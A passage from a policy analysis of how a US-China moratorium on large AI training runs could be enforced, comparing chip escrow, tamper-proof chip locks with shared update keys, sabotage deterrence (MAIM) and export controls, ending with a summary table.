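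Equal deposits would also demand a larger sacrifice from China, which has fewer chips. Going by the Korea Times' shares, 500,000 chips would be about a sixth of China's stock. Beijing would probably want each side to deposit the same fraction of its chips, but Washington might object that this would put far more American property at risk.

A determined leader may also accept a very large financial loss rather than change policy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, twenty times the value of the 500,000 chips, and Russia continued the war. The case is weak evidence about whether threatening such a loss would deter anyone, because those governments had not clearly announced the penalty in advance.

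### Chips that block forbidden work

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes a forbidden act very difficult or impossible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one into AI chips.

One proposal is to seal each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure, with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. This "guarantee processor" could count the operations in a training run and combine its count with those of other devices. It could then sign a statement that the total was below an agreed cap, without revealing the exact figure. It could also stop the run at the cap if its owners or governments wanted enforcement. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the device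 should be able to disable the chip permanently before an attacker could get around the rules, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

Software updates could change the rules. To make sure every device received the updates, the guarantee processor might require a new one every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

#### How close the technology is

Parts of this system exist. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure cryptography on chips would take one to three years to develop, and chips that reveal tampering one to five. Many AI chips can already perform the cryptography, but the complete device would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and could experiment on them in its laboratories. In February 2026, Patell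 and Guest still thought such a device might take several years to develop.

Each government would also have to trust a device that the other had helped to make. Suspicion would have some basis, since the US National Security Agency may have deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The blocs could likewise put one enclosure inside another. Duplicating the security equipment might raise its cost from 5 percent to 10 percent of the cost of the AI chip. Alternatively, engineers from both sides could design the device together and justify every choice.

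Inspectors would then have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and with 3,000 the chance would be 95 percent. That is reasonable protection against a large secret training run but much weaker protection against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to copy a finished model.

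None of this would restrain the millions of ordinary chips already in use. Inspectors would still have to track those chips unless engineers found a way to add the enclosure and the second processor to them.

#### Who holds the keys after an election

If Washington alone could approve updates for American chips, a new president could quickly remove the limits on them. The electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, have a similar weakness. They stop an officer from using a weapon without authorization, but, as Patell and Guest note, they do not stop the military as a whole.

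If every update needed both American and Chinese approval, a president who left the moratorium would still own the chips but could not change their rules. Within three months the last update would expire and the chips would stop. To train a forbidden model, American engineers would first have to defeat the enclosures or manufacture new chips without them. Breakout time would therefore depend on how long that took, instead of being a matter of days.

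The same arrangement would let Beijing shut down a large part of the American economy by withholding an update, perhaps in a dispute over tariffs. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback. These rules could, for example, let chips without a current update keep running existing models but not train new ones, so that a quarrel would not cut off hospitals and banks. Even then, the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept military computers that need China's permission to train a model. If it demanded an exemption, the exempt chips would be the obvious ones to use after the United States left the moratorium. A software flaw or a stolen key could also disable or unlock millions of chips at once.

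Patell and Guest consider an alternative in which clear evidence of a violation automatically locks or destroys important assets, such as a military data center's power supply. This goes further than the snapback of sanctions on Iran because no official would have to decide to impose the penalty. But a rival would have a strong reason to fake the evidence, and the more damaging the penalty, the more certain a government would want to be that nobody could fake it.

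### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage, unlike a deposit or a chip lock, does not need the consent of the government it is meant to restrain. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, as Fujimoto and Benz summarize it, a state that tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

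The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. Choussat and Khoja mention corrupting a model's training data and attacking chips in the style of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM describes the present situation because states can already carry out enough of this sabotage.

Under a moratorium, the threat would be that a country that left could not finish its forbidden model. Speed is the main advantage. A country with a million chips that ignored its notice period could complete the training run in the earlier example in 14.5 days, before tariffs had much effect. A cyberattack prepared in advance might stop the run in time.

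Sabotage would probably have to be repeated. If attackers had a 50 percent chance of ruining each training attempt just before it finished, training would take 29 days on average, and with a 90 percent chance it would take 145. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. Sabotage looks better suited to gaining time for negotiation than to enforcing a pause for years.

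#### Would the saboteur know what to attack?

An attacker that wants to sabotage a secret project may not know where it is or how close it is to success. Choussat and Khoja again reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and add that rivals could plant spyware in equipment before delivery. This argument is persuasive for a well-known laboratory, but less so for a disguised government site with few staff.

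The objection matters less when a government announces that it is leaving the moratorium. A moratorium would also give the threat a clearer trigger, because a training run above the cap is easier to identify than a bid for dominance.

#### Could it start a war?

A government whose data centers suddenly failed might think a larger attack was coming. Choussat and Khoja accept that retaliation could spiral into a wider conflict, and cite this danger as a reason to slow down together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

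Those measures could prevent some misunderstandings, but they would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A Chinese missile strike on American soil would risk nuclear retaliation, so an American president might reasonably doubt that Beijing would order one. A threat of covert cyberattacks is more believable, but such attacks are less certain to work.

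#### What if one side is easier to hurt?

Deterrence is weaker if one country can protect its data centers better than the other. But Choussat and Khoja argue that both countries are exposed, because AI development is inherently vulnerable to cyberattack and the chip industry is so specialized that either country could disrupt it by sabotaging key suppliers. There is some evidence that China could carry out its side of the threat. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had maintained access to critical infrastructure in the United States. Patell and Guest note that this access may already let China cut off power to some data centers.

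Although both countries are exposed to sabotage, one may be more exposed than the other, and the balance could shift. A country ahead in AI might use its best models to find and repair weaknesses in its own networks. It would then have less reason to fear sabotage at the time when leaving the moratorium was most rewarding.

Preparing for sabotage could also undermine inspection, since a government that expected an attack would have good reason to keep foreign inspectors out, as in the Iraqi case.

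### Cutting off chips

Choussat and Khoja's other fallback is export controls. They are much less likely than sabotage to start a war, and governments know how to impose them.

A chip embargo would take effect too late to prevent a breakout, because the forbidden training run would use chips the country already had. The embargo would matter more over several years. If the country's stock would otherwise have doubled every year, after three years it would have only an eighth of the chips it would have had without the embargo. An embargo could therefore make a lead gained through a breakout hard to keep.

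An embargo would also threaten China more than the United States. The United States designs most of the leading AI chips and has persuaded allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, so it could do lasting harm to China. If the United States left the moratorium, China would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and other American partners to join an embargo against Washington, which they would be very unlikely to do. China could instead restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals. Those controls helped bring about the trade truce of October 2025, which suggests they can influence an American president, but they would not disable chips American companies already owned.

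Washington's threat is also limited, because Washington can only take away what China still receives, and it already denies China many advanced chips. A stronger penalty would require giving China more to lose, through something like the installments of computing power suggested earlier. If Washington supplied these as chips, each delivery would have to be small enough that China still needed the next one.

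### A leader who does not care about reputation

The table shows what a new leader would lose by breaking the moratorium, even if that leader did not care about the country's reputation, thought the predecessor's promise was foolish and could count on the party's support.

| Mechanism | What the leader would still lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Very little | Voters may not punish the breach |
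| Money already spent on the agreement | Nothing more | The predecessor paid it |
| Payments still due | Nothing more, since they are due either way | The leader can stop paying |
| Chips in escrow | The chips abroad | Too small a deposit, or a host that will not act |
| Chip locks with shared keys | The use of the chips until engineers defeat the locks | Not ready, and politically hard to accept |
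| Sabotage | Time, and possibly data centers | Risk of war, and doubt that the rival would act |
| Export controls | Future chips and equipment | Slow, and much weaker against the United States |

Escrow, chip locks, sabotage and export controls can all hurt a leader who doesn't care about reputation, because they affect money, machines or time. But escrow and sabotage still require another government to act against a powerful country, and the government that has to act can also back down or change leaders. A lock with shared keys doesn't require anyone to decide to act when a country quits, since the chips stop working if nobody approves an update.

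A leader who planned ahead could weaken most of these penalties before announcing a withdrawal. The government could let the deposit abroad lose value, stockpile chips and minerals, move data centers behind better defenses and order new chips without locks for its armed forces. Each of these steps could have an innocent explanation. An agreement could treat some of them as violations, especially failing to add to the deposit or producing unlocked chips. The other side could then respond while the departing country still had something to lose.
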